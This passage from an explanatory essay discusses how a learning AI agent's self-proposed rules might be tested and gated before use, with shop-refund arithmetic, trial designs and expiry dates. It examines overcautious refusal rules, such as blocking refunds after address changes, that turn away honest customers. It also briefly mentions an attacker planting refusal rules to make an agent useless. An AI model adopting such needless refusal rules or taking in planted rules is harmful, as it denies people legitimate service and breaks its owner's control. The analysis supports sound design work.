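A delay of 33 days hardly matters for a rule that stays correct for several years. If the rule stays correct for only 60 days, the delay takes up more than half of that time. If a delivery strike lasts ten days, a rule to stop promising next-day delivery will pass the gate about three weeks after the strike has ended.

Behdin and colleagues simulated such a problem with a pendulum that an agent has to swing upright and balance. In one version, friction at the joint grew as if it were rusting. One agent learned at every step. They saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the fixed copies did as well as the learner once it had found a good policy. With the rusting one, the copies' performance fell because they had not learned to push hard enough.

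Friction grew roughly with the square of time, so the same delay became a greater disadvantage as the experiment went on. With exactly quadratic growth, friction would increase 15 times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as in the first 30,000. An update schedule that works at first may therefore be too slow later. The fixed copies were not tested before the agent used them, so the delay had no safety benefit and the experiment shows only the disadvantages of waiting.

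However, urgency does not make an untested rule safer. Blackbox solved far fewer problems under the protocol designed for urgent settings. During the strike, a person could approve the delivery rule within an hour. If no one has time to review a rule, the agent can use a cautious default that its designers tested in advance, such as promising no delivery date.

### When only use can supply the evidence

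Some rules call for an action that the existing procedure never takes. Suppose the agent learns to offer customers a $30 voucher in place of a $25 refund. Shadow testing can record when the agent would make the offer, but not whether the customer would have accepted it. No case would give useful feedback, so the wait for enough of it would never end.

A small trial can resolve this. If the shop makes the offer in 10% of matching cases and records every result, it will have 13 results after about 33 days. With p = 0.9 and h = 20b, each trial use loses 1.1b on average, or about 14b in total. If the trial reliably detects a bad rule, full use afterwards gains an average of 3.6b a day, which recovers the expected loss in four days. With these numbers, immediate full use would be a bad choice, but never trying the rule would be worse if the offer remains useful for months.

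Lyft faced this difficulty when it introduced a system that learns how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next, so Lyft couldn't tell from old records what a different system would have achieved. It alternated between systems in live service and compared the results before releasing the new one everywhere. Behdin and colleagues report that the new system brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. These trials tested the learning system as a whole, and Lyft did not then test each later change separately before letting it take effect.

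A gate can create the same problem by requiring evidence that only active rules can produce. In *Continual-ARC*, an agent framework called openclaw moved a note into long-term memory only after the agent had found it several times through its own searches. The agent rarely searched, and at its least thorough setting most searches failed because the researchers had misconfigured them. The gate never promoted a note. Fixing the search configuration did not help in a shorter test. When the agent met a type of puzzle it had solved before, its earlier correct answer never resurfaced. An operator who saw only the growing store of notes could easily have thought the agent was learning.

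### Ways to shorten the wait

Often the easiest way to shorten the wait is to check the requests that the new rule applies to. If the shop's supervisor checks a random 10% of its 2,000 daily requests, an average of only 0.4 of those 200 checks concern the refund rule. Checking all four matching requests each day instead would produce 13 labelled cases in just over three days, with only 13 checks. Doing this for 100 candidate rules would take as many as 1,300 checks. The supervisor should decide each case before seeing the rule's answer, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

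Replaying past cases can remove the wait, as in VEPA, but the cases that suggested a rule are not a fair test of it. Formal checks like Gordon's and simulations like the one in REINS are also fast, but they cover only the properties and dangers that someone has put into the model.

A designer can instead apply the rule immediately to a narrow part of its scope. The refund rule could start with phone cases, mugs and socks. This limits the harm, but it does not shorten the wait for the full rule. If those goods make up a quarter of matching requests, collecting 13 labelled cases from them will take 130 days instead of 33, and none of them will test the rule on gift cards. Narrow use helps most when the narrow rule is valuable in itself.

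Immediate use is also less dangerous when the agent's actions can be undone. The shop could hold each automatic refund for 48 hours before sending the money. That helps only if somebody finds the mistake in that time, and checking 10% of refunds would miss nine mistakes out of ten. Even if the shop cancels a payment, the customer may have relied on the promised money, and the agent may have learned another rule from the apparent success.

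An expiry date limits how long a mistaken rule can last unnoticed. If the refund rule expires after 30 days, the agent can use it about 120 times before someone has to renew it. For rare situations, a limit on the number of uses works better, because a rule about account takeovers would probably be used once or not at all before its expiry date. Expiry does little against a rule that causes serious harm the first time it is used, and automatic renewal would remove the protection. Letting a useful restriction expire can also be dangerous if an attacker knows the date.

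### Faster promotion of restrictive rules

Designers may want to promote rules that refuse actions sooner than rules that allow them. Nguyen and colleagues provide separate error limits, which would let the shop accept a 20% error rate for refusals. Three clean cases would then be enough at the median, and at 0.4 labelled cases a day, the wait would fall from 33 days to about eight.

Wrongly refusing a refund is often safer than wrongly paying one, because the shop can pay a refund later but may never recover the money once it is paid. Yet a restrictive rule can also harm people by blocking something they need. Suppose that, after three thefts that each followed a change of address, the agent learns to refuse refunds to anyone who has changed their address in the past week. Most people who change their address have moved, and some of them want a refund because their parcel went to the old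 address. If 1% of matching requests are fraudulent, the rule turns away 99 honest customers for each thief. In a hospital, a rule that blocked unusually high doses could stop a patient from getting emergency treatment in time.

The inequality for immediate use also applies here, with h as the harm of a wrongly blocked action. An attacker could also exploit a gate that easily approves rules for refusing, by planting rules that make the agent useless to its owner.

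Wrong refusals can be harder to discover than wrong permissions. A bad refund eventually appears in the accounts, but a customer who gives up after a refusal may leave no record that the refusal was wrong. The shop can have a person decide a random sample of the cases the rule would refuse, which provides the missing evidence and helps some of the customers who would have been turned away.
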